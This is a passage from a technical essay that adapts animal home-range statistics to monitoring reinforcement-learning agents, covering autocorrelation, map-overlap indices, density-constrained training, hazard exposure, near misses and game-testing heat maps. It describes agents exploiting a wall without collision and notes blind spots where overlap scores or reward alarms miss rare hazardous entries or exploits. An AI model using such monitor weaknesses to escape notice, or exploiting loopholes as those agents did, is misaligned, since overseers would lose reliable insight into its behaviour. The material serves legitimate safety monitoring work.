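where T is the length of the record. The range-crossing time τ is the time it takes for the correlation between an animal's positions to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. Suppose that a patrol robot's log covers 10,000 steps and the robot takes about 500 steps to cross the area it uses. Then N is about 10,000/500 = 20. Recording its position ten times per step would produce 100,000 rows and leave N at 20. Silva, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Too Few, Too Many, or Just Right?*, make the same point about animals. If an animal crosses its range once a day, ten days of tracking are worth about ten independent positions, whether the tag records every second or every hour.

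This affects the patrol robot's map in two ways. If the robot's positions have a spread of 10 metres, the default formula gives a bandwidth of 2.2 metres for 10,000 independent positions but 6.1 metres for 20. The narrower map would show detail that the data can't support. The effect on estimates of time is larger still. Suppose the robot spends 10% of its time in a storeroom. With 10,000 independent observations, the standard error of that figure would be 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 15% after retraining would look unmistakable. With 20, the standard error is 6.7 points and the same rise could easily be chance. (The true figure may be somewhere between, because visits to one room can be less correlated than positions across the whole building.)

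Ignoring autocorrelation also makes ranges look too small. In *Autocorrelation-informed home range estimation*, Silva, Fleming and colleagues cite a comparison of 369 tracking records, all but one strongly autocorrelated. Conventional methods underestimated the range by an average factor of about 2 to 13, depending on the method. An observer who mapped an agent with these methods would underestimate how far it is likely to roam.

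The usual correction is autocorrelated kernel density estimation. The researcher first checks that the animal has settled in an area by plotting the average squared distance between pairs of positions against the time between them. For a settled animal, the curve rises and then levels off. The researcher then fits several movement models to the track. The simplest treats positions as independent. Others allow for correlation in position or in both position and velocity. The researcher uses a statistical score to pick the model that best balances fit against complexity, and the software uses that model's correlation structure to choose the bandwidth. The method tends to make the map slightly too wide when N is small, so a further correction pulls the contours inward. The older remedy of deleting positions until the rest are nearly independent is unnecessary because the model accounts for the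 correlation.

Animals often fail the check for settled movement. Winner and colleagues dropped 13 of their 36 Mongolian gazelles because they showed no sign of staying within a range. *Social and environmental transmission spread different sets of gut microbes* mapped only 104 of 157 wild mice because the others lacked a complete and stable record. A learning agent would often fail the same check while its policy is still changing, so the observer would have to map a saved copy of the policy.

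Resets can raise the effective sample size. Splitting the patrol robot's 10,000 steps into 100 episodes of 100 steps, each from a newly drawn starting point, would give at least 100 independent observations instead of 20. But the robot covers only a small part of its range in 100 steps, so the map would mostly show where the experimenter put it. Episodes several times longer than the crossing time avoid this, though they allow fewer new starting points. The arena task doesn't have this problem because each run is a complete journey from entrance to goal. A thousand runs are close to a thousand independent observations, and if none of them begins with a wait, the true rate at which that agent's runs begin with one is very probably below 0.3%.

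However, that figure applies to only one trained network. Another network trained the same way from a different random start might behave differently, and more runs of the first network would not reveal this. When Silva and colleagues plan animal studies, they decide separately how long to track each individual and how many individuals to track. For agents, the number of individuals is the number of separate training runs. This matters especially for the modified agent, because its training was unstable and Han and colleagues chose the best-performing version for their density plots.

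A map also needs correcting when its log records some periods more often than others. Some systems save every step during an alarm and only occasional steps otherwise, which makes alarms look more common than they are. *Utilization Distribution Estimation Using Weighted Kernel Density Estimators* (Fieberg, 2007) corrects for this by giving less weight to positions from over-recorded periods. In simulations, the weighted maps were considerably more accurate than unweighted ones when recording was uneven.

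### Where this run went and where future runs will go

A kernel density map of this kind estimates the range distribution, which describes long-run use of space. An investigator can use it to estimate how much time a policy will spend near the stairs over the next thousand runs, or how much floor space to keep clear for a robot. An investigator who wants to know whether the agent passed through a restricted room last Tuesday needs the occurrence distribution, which describes where the agent may have gone during one particular run. Alston and colleagues recommend the occurrence distribution for studying whether an animal visited a given place, where it crossed a road, and when two animals might have met.

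For an agent, the occurrence distribution is useful only when the log has gaps. A common estimator, the Brownian bridge, models the missing movement between two recorded positions as random wandering that starts at one and ends at the other. The uncertainty is therefore greatest about halfway between them. In a simulator, rerunning the episode with the same random seed may recover the missing steps. That would not have worked in Han and colleagues' simulator, which varied the robot's starting position even when the seed was fixed.

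The two kinds of map also need different tests. A researcher can test an occurrence map by hiding some positions from the middle of a run and checking whether a map drawn from the rest predicts them. The test for a range map is to draw it from the first half of a record and count how much of the second half falls inside. Alston and colleagues ran this second test on both kinds of map for 369 animals of 27 species. On average, the 95% areas from range estimates contained roughly the right percentage of later positions, while those from occurrence estimates contained too few.

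The range test could serve as a simple alarm for agents. An observer would draw the 95% contour from 500 runs of a trusted policy, confirm that about 95% of the steps in another 500 of its runs fall inside, and repeat the count after each round of training. A fall to 85% would mean the agent had begun to use places it used to avoid or rarely reach. The test would not detect changes in behavior inside the contour, such as spending twice as long beside a hazard that the trusted policy already passed.

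### Comparing two maps

Comparing an agent with a mouse, or with its own earlier version, requires a measure of how much their ranges overlap. The simplest measures give the share of one range's area that lies inside the other, and the result can depend on which range is the base. Signer and Fieberg drew one fisher's home range both as a kernel contour and as a polygon around the outer points. At the 95% level, 99% of the polygon lay inside the kernel range, but only 63% of the kernel range lay inside the polygon.

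Han and colleagues do not give a formula for their overlap figure, but they say it measures whether mice and agents visited the same states, not how often. It could be the share of the mice's cells that the agent also visited, or the share of all visited cells that both visited. Either way, an agent that covers 21.3% of the arena can't score more than 21.3/77 = 28% against mice that cover 77%, even if the mice visited every cell it enters. The 20.9% overlap is therefore low largely because the agent covered little ground. If the coverage and overlap figures come from the same maps, the mice also visited at least three-quarters of the agent's cells.

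Coverage also grows with the number of individuals included in a map. Han and colleagues did not average several agents' maps because, if one agent kept to the top of the arena and another to the bottom, the combined map would wrongly suggest that both had explored widely. The 77% figure for mice has the same problem if it combines all eight animals. The modified agent's figure may have it too, because Han and colleagues collected data for the comparison with mice from two versions of that agent, trained with different penalties.

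The Bhattacharyya coefficient takes account of time as well as territory. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of time that two agents spend in cell i, it is

BC = Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

and for smooth maps an integral replaces the sum. It equals 1 when the maps are identical and 0 when they have no place in common, and it does not depend on which map comes first. Another index, the volume of intersection, adds up the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ in each cell. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of time that would have to move to turn one map into the other. Winner and colleagues consider both indices sound but prefer the Bhattacharyya coefficient, partly because they could derive a confidence interval for it.

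These invented pairs of agents show how far the measures can disagree.

| Pair of agents | Cells in common | Bhattacharyya coefficient | Volume of intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same ten cells, but each spends 91% of its time in a different one and 1% in each of the rest | 100% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Both spread their time evenly over ten cells, but one spends 1% of its time in 40 others | 20% | 0.995 | 0.99 |

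In the first row, a coverage measure like Han and colleagues' would miss a large difference in behaviour. So an overlap of 86.1% does not show that the modified agent divided its time as the mice did, and Han and colleagues note that it used the middle of the arena more and the walls less. In the second row, coverage detects a difference that the other two indices almost miss. If the 40 extra cells were hazardous, a Bhattacharyya coefficient of 0.995 would be falsely reassuring. An agent that moves a small share ε of its time from familiar places to places the reference never visits can still have a coefficient of √(1 − ε), or 0.9995 if ε is one in a thousand. Observers should count newly visited cells to find rare entries into dangerous places, and use the Bhattacharyya coefficient to find broad shifts in how the agent spends its time.

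Errors in two maps carry over into the overlap between them. The gazelles in Winner and colleagues' study took an average of 111.5 days to cross their ranges, and the average effective sample size was only 6.1. The median overlap between pairs was 0.13 when the researchers ignored autocorrelation and 0.66 when they modelled it. For one pair, the overlap was 0.02 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.03) with conventional maps, which ignore autocorrelation, and 0.80 (0.22 to 0.99) with the corrected maps. The conventional estimate was almost certainly wrong, despite its much narrower interval. For the same reason, two copies of the same policy could look like different agents if each were mapped from one short run.

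An overlap below 1 is not enough to show a change, because two imperfect maps of the same animal will also differ. *Quantifying home range overlap* (2005) compared maps of a single white-tailed deer made from satellite positions and from radio tracking. An observer can get a similar baseline for an agent by splitting the trusted policy's runs into two random halves, calculating the overlap between them, and repeating this many times. If the halves usually overlap by 0.96 to 0.98, a score of 0.97 for a new policy is normal, while 0.85 is low enough to investigate. The new policy's map must use the same number of runs as each half, since maps based on less data tend to overlap less.

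### Is an agent that differs from a mouse unsafe?

The case for using mice as a standard is that they performed better than the agents. Mice failed in 14% of runs, while the standard agent failed in about 20%, or roughly 40% more often. Mice also learned to avoid the robot after one puff of air, while the agents needed several.

But much of the difference between the two maps has no clear connection with safety. Han and colleagues suggest that rodents follow walls out of innate habit, even after they have mastered a task. An agent without that habit might cross the middle safely when the predator robot is elsewhere. In a warehouse where forklifts drive along the walls, a robot that followed walls like a mouse would be in more danger than one that kept to the centre. Wide coverage isn't a sign of caution either, since the safest policy might be to use a single sheltered route every time, which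 would cover little of the arena and overlap poorly with the mice's map.

The most important figure missing from the first table is how often the modified agent got through uncaught. Han and colleagues report this only for the mice and the standard agent. Without it, the rise in overlap shows that the modified agent became more like a mouse, but not that it became safer. For example, an agent could wait at the entrance and take twice as long, but still be caught just as often.

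A dense patch on the map is equally hard to interpret on its own. The mice lingered near the entrance, which Han and colleagues interpret as gathering information before moving, but an agent that had not learned to leave the entrance would produce the same patch. *The time frame of home‐range studies* similarly distinguishes how much an animal uses a place from what the place does for it, and notes that most home-range studies describe only how animals divide their time.

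### A map of the floor when the danger moves

A map of positions in the arena omits the most important information, the robot's location. Two agents could each cross the central cells in half their runs and produce identical maps at any bandwidth, even if one crosses only when the robot is at the far end and the other crosses whether or not the robot is close. Every overlap index computed from their maps would also be identical.

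For this reason, the strongest evidence of incaution in the study comes from separate measurements before and after the robot came into view. The standard agent closed in on the goal by 0.2 to 0.4 arena widths before it saw the robot and by 0.2 to 0.35 afterwards, so it hardly slowed down. The mice moved 0.05 to 0.15. Ecologists make a similar distinction between long-run and short-term questions. *Inferring resource selection and utilization distributions* (Dupont, McClintock and colleagues, 2026) treats the utilization distribution as an unchanging long-run pattern, and gives the effect of a predator's immediate presence as an example of a short-term question that suits models of individual steps.

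A visitation map can still help if its coordinates are relative to the predator. An observer can record the agent's distance from the robot at every step, rather than its place on the floor, and estimate the density of those distances. Capture happens within a tenth of the arena's width, so that distance is a natural threshold. The agent that crosses without waiting for a clear path would spend visibly more time just outside it than the agent that waits. Adding direction, or the agent's position on the floor, would show where the close encounters happen, but each extra coordinate leaves less data for estimating the density at any point.

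A simulator's log can include the robot's true position at every step, but the agent knows that position only when the robot is in view. Distances based on the true position measure how much danger the agent was in. To judge whether the agent behaved cautiously, the observer should draw separate maps for steps when the robot was visible and steps when it was hidden. The mice tended to pause when they couldn't see the robot, so their pauses would show up in the map of hidden steps.

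## Training near a hazard: measuring exposure and limiting density

Han and colleagues drew their maps after training, when the agents had already made their mistakes. A map can also steer the training itself. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set limits on how much time an agent may spend in each state, and designed a training method that penalises the agent where it exceeds them. They measure time in a state by its density,

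ρ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

which is the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. It is the occupancy measure summed over actions and without the factor (1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the densities of all states add up to 100 instead of 1.

### Limits on density, on cost and on entry

Most earlier methods for safe training limit an expected cost. The designer gives each bad state a cost c(s) and requires the expected total to stay below a threshold η. Qin and colleagues limit each state separately:

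expected cost: Σ ρ(s) c(s) ≤ η

density: ρmin(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρmax(s) for every state s

Suppose a robot may spend up to 5% of its time in each of two fragile rooms. A cost of 1 per step in either room, with a threshold of 10% of the robot's time, would also let it spend 10% in one room and none in the other. A separate cost function for each room would fix this, but a map with thousands of limits would need thousands of cost functions, and a continuous space would need infinitely many. Converting a cost limit into a density constraint is easy, because an expected cost is a weighted sum of densities.

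Neither kind of limit controls how time in the hazard is divided among runs. For example, two policies might each be tested in 100 runs of 100 steps. One spends a single step in the hazard in every run, while the other spends one whole run there and avoids it in the other 99. Both spend 1% of their time in the hazard, but if one step there would destroy a robot, the first policy would lose 100 robots and the second would lose one.

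Some recent work therefore limits the chance of ever entering a hazard. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of limit and cumulative limits as two cases of one problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gets the probability of entry from a map by changing the model so that an agent can never leave the hazard. The share of runs in the hazard at the last step then equals the share that ever entered it. An observer can do the same with a log by marking every step after the first entry as a hazard step.

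### How a density limit becomes a penalty

The method relies on two ways of writing the same return. One takes the value V(s) of each possible starting state, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there on, and weights it by φ(s), the chance of starting there. The other is the familiar sum of each state's reward r(s) weighted by its density:

Σ φ(s) V(s) = Σ ρ(s) r(s)

This is the duality between value and density. To impose an upper limit, Qin and colleagues give each state a penalty σ(s), which is never negative, and charge the agent for the excess over the limit. The objective becomes

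Σ ρ(s) r(s) − Σ σ(s) [ρ(s) − ρmax(s)] = Σ ρ(s) [r(s) − σ(s)] + Σ σ(s) ρmax(s)

The last sum does not depend on the policy, so for any fixed set of penalties, the best policy maximises the ordinary return with reward r − σ. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to search for it. A lower limit works the same way, with a bonus in place of the penalty.

In each iteration, the algorithm trains a policy on the adjusted reward, runs it to estimate the state densities, and changes each state's penalty by α[ρ(s) − ρmax(s)], where the step size α controls how fast penalties change. Penalties cannot fall below zero. Training ends when no state's density exceeds its limit and only states exactly at their limit still have penalties.

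In Island Navigation, another of the 2017 grids, the agent crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends if it walks into the water. When Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on this reward, the models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. The reward made the mistake worse, because a model that enters the water after two steps scores −2, while one that wanders for all 50 steps scores −50. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one training run, but not consistently across runs.

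Suppose a limit allows at most 1% of episodes to end in the water, with α = 10 and no discounting. While every episode ends in drowning, the density of the water is 1 and the penalty rises by 10 × (1 − 0.01) = 9.9 per round. A model that has not found the goal scores higher by drowning than by wandering until the penalty passes 48, which takes five rounds, or 500 drownings at 100 episodes per round. The penalty then falls by 0.1 in every round without a drowning, until drowning scores higher again. In the long run the model would drown in about one round in a hundred, which is the most the limit permits, because training will use the full allowance if that earns reward.

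A larger α would reduce the early drownings. But *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) warns that penalties that change too fast can overshoot and destabilise training, while penalties that change slowly leave the policy violating its constraints for many iterations.

### What the experiments showed

In their main test, Qin and colleagues routed simulated electric vehicles through Manhattan, on a network of 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The vehicles had to keep enough charge without crowding any station, but charging for longer made crowding worse. Over ten trials, the density method kept vehicle densities within their limits, while three methods based on expected cost exceeded them. All four kept enough charge, and the density method earned the highest reward. However, each episode contained only one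 vehicle, and they added up 2,000 episodes to represent 2,000 vehicles. The limit therefore controls a station's average load and would not stop fifty vehicles from arriving at once.

A second task set minimum densities, requiring delivery vans to visit every service point often enough on their way to a shipping centre. Qin and colleagues used this task to compare their rule for updating penalties with a random search over penalties. The table gives the time in seconds each method took to find a policy that met every limit.

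| Service points | Minimum 0.1, density method | Minimum 0.1, random search | Minimum 0.5, density method | Minimum 0.5, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 163.69 | 4.31 | 466.32 |
| 20 | 3.41 | 227.15 | 5.28 | none within 600 |
| 100 | 3.53 | 161.62 | 153.86 | none within 600 |

The density method was much faster, but it did not always find the shortest routes. With ten service points, the vans' average distance was 2.91 at a minimum of 0.1 and 2.66 at the stricter minimum of 0.3. Any policy that meets the stricter minimum also meets the looser one, so unless the road networks differed, an average of 2.66 was also possible at 0.1.

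In a Mars rover task with one danger zone and one limit on total time inside it, the density method did about as well as RCPO, which tunes the size of a single penalty. The two should perform similarly here, because a limit on total time can also be written as a limit on expected cost. The density method also generally earned more reward on five standard benchmarks, but those used ordinary cost limits, so the gain can't come from setting a limit for each state.

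De Cooman and Suykens tested density limits on two smaller problems. In the first, a grid beside a cliff, they capped the agent's time on two unstable squares near the edge, and it learned to walk around them. In the second, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright while avoiding one quarter of its range of states. Some visits to that region remained because random starting positions could place the pendulum there. No penalty can remove these visits, so the agent cannot meet a limit set below the share that the starts contribute.

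### Violations at the start of training

Qin and colleagues state that their algorithm does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limits during training, and they report occasional violations in the first iterations. These are likely because every penalty starts at zero and rises only after the agent has spent too much time in a state. Their convergence proof concerns the penalties' final values, but unsafe exploration happens mostly at the beginning, when the agent knows least. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration by its requirement that every intermediate policy be safe, as well as the final one.

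Later work has the same difficulty. *MC-CPO* (2026) trained a tutoring agent under safety constraints and got violations close to zero only "after initial transients". An agent trained without the constraints violated them in nearly every episode, and a filter applied only at evaluation left behaviour during training unchanged. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers training objectives that depend on the occupancy measure in general. It includes density limits among its examples, citing Qin and colleagues, but replaces the strict limit with a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. An excess of 0.1 is therefore penalised 10,000 times as heavily as an excess of 0.001, so a rare visit to a deadly state adds almost no penalty unless the penalty's overall weight is enormous.

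Other methods do offer guarantees during training, but with conditions or limits. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, there is a probability of at least 1 − Tδ that every policy the algorithm runs in T updates stays within its limits. If δ is one in a million and there are 10,000 updates, the guarantee allows up to a 1% chance of failure somewhere in training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its safety constraint satisfiable throughout learning, under an assumption about the policies available beforehand. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose subtitle includes "Zero Constraint Violation", presents one version of its method that allows a bounded amount of violation while it estimates what is safe. Designers without a known safe starting point should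 expect some violations while the agent learns what is safe.

### Hazard exposure and the smoothing error

Hazard exposure is the share of time an agent spends in hazardous states. It equals the sum of p(s) over H, where p(s) is the visitation map's value for state s, the share of time spent there, and H is the set of hazardous states. With a complete log, an observer can divide the number of steps in the hazard by the total number of steps.

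Harm can be serious even when exposure is tiny. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on Island Navigation for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. A hundred entries in a million steps is an exposure of 0.01%, which is too small to see on most maps, but each entry represents a broken robot. A map of the trained policy alone might show no exposure.

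Kernel smoothing also adds error because it spreads each recorded position over its surroundings. Suppose an agent always stays exactly 1 unit from the straight edge of a hazard, and the observer uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5. The edge is two standard deviations away, so about 2.3% of the estimated mass lies inside a hazard that the agent has never entered. A bandwidth of 1 would give 16%, and one of 0.25 would give 0.003%. More data reduces this error only by narrowing the bandwidth, and under the default rule for two-dimensional maps, halving the bandwidth requires 64 times as many positions.

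The opposite error, underestimating exposure, is more dangerous. If an agent always stands in the middle of a crack 0.2 units wide, an estimate using the same kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5 places only 16% of its time there.

Qin and colleagues estimate density with a kernel in continuous spaces, so this error can affect training as well as monitoring. An agent that stays on the safe side of an edge could still appear to exceed a strict density limit inside the hazard, and the penalties there would keep rising. Because their method interpolates penalties between sampled points, some of the penalty would extend into the safe area and push the agent farther from the edge. This might provide a useful safety margin, but its width would depend on the kernel's bandwidth and the spacing of the samples rather than on how dangerous the hazard is.

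*VIP* (2026), which estimates the density of a robot swarm inside a virtual tube, rescales the map wherever the boundary cuts off part of a kernel. This correction is right for a wall, but at a cliff edge it would set the exposure to zero by assuming that the agent never goes over. It is better to calculate exposure from the unsmoothed positions, unless they come from an imprecise sensor. If the sensor's error is about 0.5 units, 2.3% is a reasonable estimate of how often the robot was actually over the edge.

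### What a clean record proves

A count of zero hazard entries does not rule out risk. If each episode independently has a probability p of entering the hazard, the chance of seeing no entries in 1,000 episodes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.003, so after 1,000 episodes without an entry, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million episodes without an entry.

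The four larger language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training averaged between 43.70 and 45.98 points on Island Navigation. An episode that ended in drowning would score below zero, and the scores varied too little to include one, so no model drowned in its 100 episodes. This rules out a drowning rate above about 3%, but a rate of 1% is still possible.

The calculation also assumes a fixed policy, so 1,000 clean episodes in the middle of training don't establish a limit for the final policy. Episodes in which the agent never went near the hazard provide little evidence about what it does there. If the agent reached the water's edge in only 200 of the 1,000 episodes, the limit per approach is 1.5%, not 0.3%. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which analyses how agents overlook safety constraints in long tasks, likewise counts safety-critical opportunities rather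 than turns of dialogue. If every opportunity carries at least some fixed risk, the probability of at least one entry approaches 1 as opportunities accumulate. At a risk of 0.3% each, 1,000 opportunities give a 95% chance of at least one entry.

A proof can sometimes limit the probability that a system visits a region often, without anyone having to observe and count visits first. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) derives upper limits of this kind. Such a proof needs a mathematical model of how the system moves, and its limits are only as reliable as that model.

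### Near misses as an earlier warning

Hazard exposure records harm after it has occurred. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a drowned agent can start again, but someone monitoring a physical robot needs a warning before it first enters the hazard. Near misses can provide that warning because they are usually more common than accidents.

Leike and colleagues built a suitable measure of exposure into Island Navigation. At every step the agent receives its distance to the nearest water, counted in moves, and that distance must stay above zero even during learning. Neither of their algorithms could use the number, but an observer could log it and count the steps at distance 1, where one wrong move is fatal.

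If an agent explores by taking random actions, the number of steps it takes beside water predicts how often it will drown. When water is on one side and the agent has four possible moves, the chance of a fatal random move is ε/4 per step, where ε is the probability of acting at random. If a route includes four such steps, about 19% of episodes will end in the water when ε is 0.2, and about 1% when ε is 0.01. An observer could calculate this from the planned route before the agent drowns, and then move the route or lower ε.

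This prediction is easy only because we know the source of error. A trained network may make no mistakes at the water's edge, or may make the same mistake every time it reaches a particular square. A skilled agent can also have many near misses, since it may walk steadily along the shoreline without ever falling in.

Distance to a hazard is a poor measure of near misses when the agent can't stop at once. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading for a ledge 1.5 metres away, it has not entered the hazard but can no longer stop in time. For the same reason, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* rules out ending a run just before an unsafe state and calling it safe. A better measure for this robot is the distance left after braking, here −0.5 metres.

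Training can also keep an agent further from a hazard. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) argues that rewarding an agent for varying its actions, while forbidding unsafe ones, steers it away from places where few safe actions remain. On an island, such an agent would favour inland routes over the shore.

An observer can use a simulator, where accidents do no real damage, to test whether a near-miss count predicts accidents. The observer saves the policy at intervals during training, counts the near misses of each saved version, and then runs each one long enough to see how often it enters the hazard. If versions with more near misses don't enter the hazard more often, the count isn't measuring danger.

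## Video-game testing: finding an unintended shortcut on a heat map

Game studios train agents to find faults in a level before players do, and use visitation maps, which they call heat maps, to see where the agents went. Researchers can also plant a loophole and check whether it shows up on the map.

*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a heat map showed an unintended shortcut in a small test level at Electronic Arts. One wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid, so characters could walk through it. A scripted agent crossed the level using a navigation mesh, a prepared map of the floor that characters can walk on, and its heat map showed only the intended route. Another agent, trained by reinforcement learning, used ordinary gamepad controls and no navigation mesh.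 Its final heat map showed a path through the wall.

Maps from earlier in training show that the agent's visits covered the level fairly evenly after 5 million steps. By 30 million steps the visits had begun to concentrate, and by the end of training the agent followed a near-optimal path that used the gap.

The agent gained reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. Like the potential-based rewards discussed for the boat race, this gives no net reward for going in circles. But it doesn't favour the intended route either, because the agent gets about the same total on any path to a goal and gets it sooner by going through the wall. The fault was in the level, so checking the reward would not have revealed it.

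### Subtracting one map from another

Bergdahl and colleagues compared their heat maps by eye. An observer can make the comparison explicit with a difference map, which subtracts a reference map from the new one at every place s:

D(s) = p_new(s) − p_ref(s)

Breed, Bowen and Leonard (2013), in *Behavioral signature of intraspecific competition and density dependence in colony-breeding marine predators*, drew a kernel map of where each group of grey seals from Sable Island, Nova Scotia, foraged and subtracted one map from another. Positive areas are where one group foraged more, and negative areas are where the other did.

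Each map sums to 1, so the differences between maps sum to 0, which can be misleading. In this invented level, the intended route takes 100 steps and the shortcut takes 42.

| Part of the level | Steps, intended route | Steps, shortcut | Change in share of time | Change in share of episodes that enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | +28 points | 0 |
| Way round the wall | 60 | 0 | −60 points | −100 points |
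| Inside the wall | 0 | 2 | +5 points | +100 points |
| Goal | 20 | 20 | +28 points | 0 |

The agent behaves exactly as before at the start and the goal, which show large increases only because the episodes are shorter. The wall hardly stands out because crossing it takes two steps. A map of the share of episodes that enter each place removes the false increases and gives the wall the largest possible value.

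Early in training, comparing each checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, with the previous one is more useful than comparing it with the scripted agent. At 5 million steps the agent was still exploring widely, so a comparison with the scripted agent would show more visits almost everywhere off the intended route. As training continues, visits to most areas off the route should fall, while visits to a loophole that earns reward should rise.

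### Shuffling whole episodes

Any two maps will differ somewhat by chance, and a permutation test estimates how large that chance difference could be. The observer pools the episodes of both policies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, redraws both maps and recalculates the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the proportion of random splits that gave a difference at least as large as the original one.

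The observer should shuffle whole episodes rather than single steps. Suppose each policy has ten episodes of 200 steps, and in one of the new policy's episodes the agent got stuck in a side room for 150 steps. If the observer shuffles steps, those 150 will almost never all land in the same group again, so the side room looks like a large change. When whole episodes are shuffled, that episode lands in the new policy's group half the time, so p is 0.5. If none of the old policy's episodes entered the room, at least four of the new policy's ten would have to enter it for p to fall below 0.05.

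Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 10,000 episodes of a simulated running robot and found that rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. They resampled whole episodes to set the threshold for their alarm. However, the alarm responds to falling rewards, and a successful exploit would not make rewards fall.

Breed and colleagues shuffled whole seals for the same reason. In July, the foraging areas of young seals and adult females overlapped by 17.6%, while random groups of the same seals overlapped by 34.1% on average (p = 0.001). In August the real overlap was slightly smaller, at 16.0%, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.024) because more of the random groupings overlapped that little. *Overlap of nonbreeding wandering albatrosses with fisheries* (Warwick‐Evans, Pearmain and Phillips, 2026) used the same test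 on albatrosses from two islands. Their home ranges had a Bhattacharyya overlap of 0.77, against 0.78 for random groups, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two ranges.

If an observer tested 1,000 places on a map separately at a 5% threshold, about 50 would seem to have changed even if nothing had. *GLOW* (2026), a method for comparing sets of images, handles this problem by recording only the largest statistic from each shuffle. An observer could do the same with maps and trust only the differences that exceed 95% of those maxima. Testing a region on the same data that made it look different is also circular, but using a fresh set of episodes for the test avoids this.

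The observer can shuffle episodes to compare two particular policies, but must shuffle whole training runs to test whether a new training method produces more exploits. In *Reproductive constraints influence habitat accessibility, segregation, and preference of sympatric albatross species*, researchers took a similar precaution by drawing one trip at random for each bird. With only three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, so p cannot fall below 5%.

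### Where episodes end

In another version of their level, Bergdahl and colleagues placed five traps that an agent could enter but not leave. They plotted where the agents ended each episode, and all five traps were clearly visible. An end-state map of a fixed policy avoids the problem of correlated steps because each episode contributes only one point.

In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) counted how many episodes ended at each point of a larger level and looked for outliers. They found all the traps they had planted and a gap between two platforms where agents got stuck by accident. But a cluster of endings does not always indicate a fault, since the level also included a pit that its designers meant to trap anyone who fell in.

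A map of end states can also record successes. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26, and mapped where they shot from. In 20 separate training runs, the agents settled on only two strategies, and a map of a single agent would have shown only the one it settled on. Fuchs and colleagues then trained agents one after another, giving no reward for a shot that was the same type as an earlier strategy's and within 2 metres of that strategy's average position. Six of the strategies they found matched exploits that human testers had discovered.

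Some agents scored without shooting, and the software missed these strategies at first because it recorded positions only for shots. Another agent shot from one of two places, depending on where it started. A map would show both clusters, but about a third of the shots were taken from outside the 2-metre circle around their average position.

### Agents trained to cover the level

An agent that seeks a high score stops exploring once it finds a good route. Gordillo and colleagues instead rewarded agents for going somewhere new. An agent earned 0.5 for reaching a new point and less for each later visit, reaching zero after 500 visits. Together, 320 agents running at once covered 90% of a level 500 metres square in about 24 hours. As the researchers had planned, the agents escaped through a wall segment with a missing collision box. They also revealed an unplanned bug by getting stuck between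 two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

Later work needed less information or covered more ground. *Inspector* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent that saw only screenshots. The agent covered more of two games than a human tester did, and found a place where the player could stand in mid-air and a rock the player could walk inside. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) used a simpler method that saves the positions agents reach, returns to promising ones and takes random actions from there. It covered a city 1.5 kilometres square within 10 hours on one machine.

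*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (Celemin, 2025) uses the visitation map to decide where to send the agent next. The system smooths a grid of visits with a Gaussian kernel, directs the agent to places it knows little about, and makes it act more randomly there. In one-hour tests, it covered 2.52 times as much of the level as an agent that went to random targets without random actions. The random actions also took the agent through a "ghost wall" many more times.

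Coverage maps show where agents can go in a level, but not where a policy tends to go. Gordillo and colleagues restarted agents at rarely visited points, so the visit counts partly reflect where the software put them. An empty area on the map may still be reachable. Agents that moved at random never reached some high platforms, and their map alone would have suggested that those platforms were unreachable.

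Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026) point out in *CA2* that different actions in the same game state can run different parts of the program. An agent could therefore visit every position in the game without triggering faulty code.

### Why the wall was easy to find

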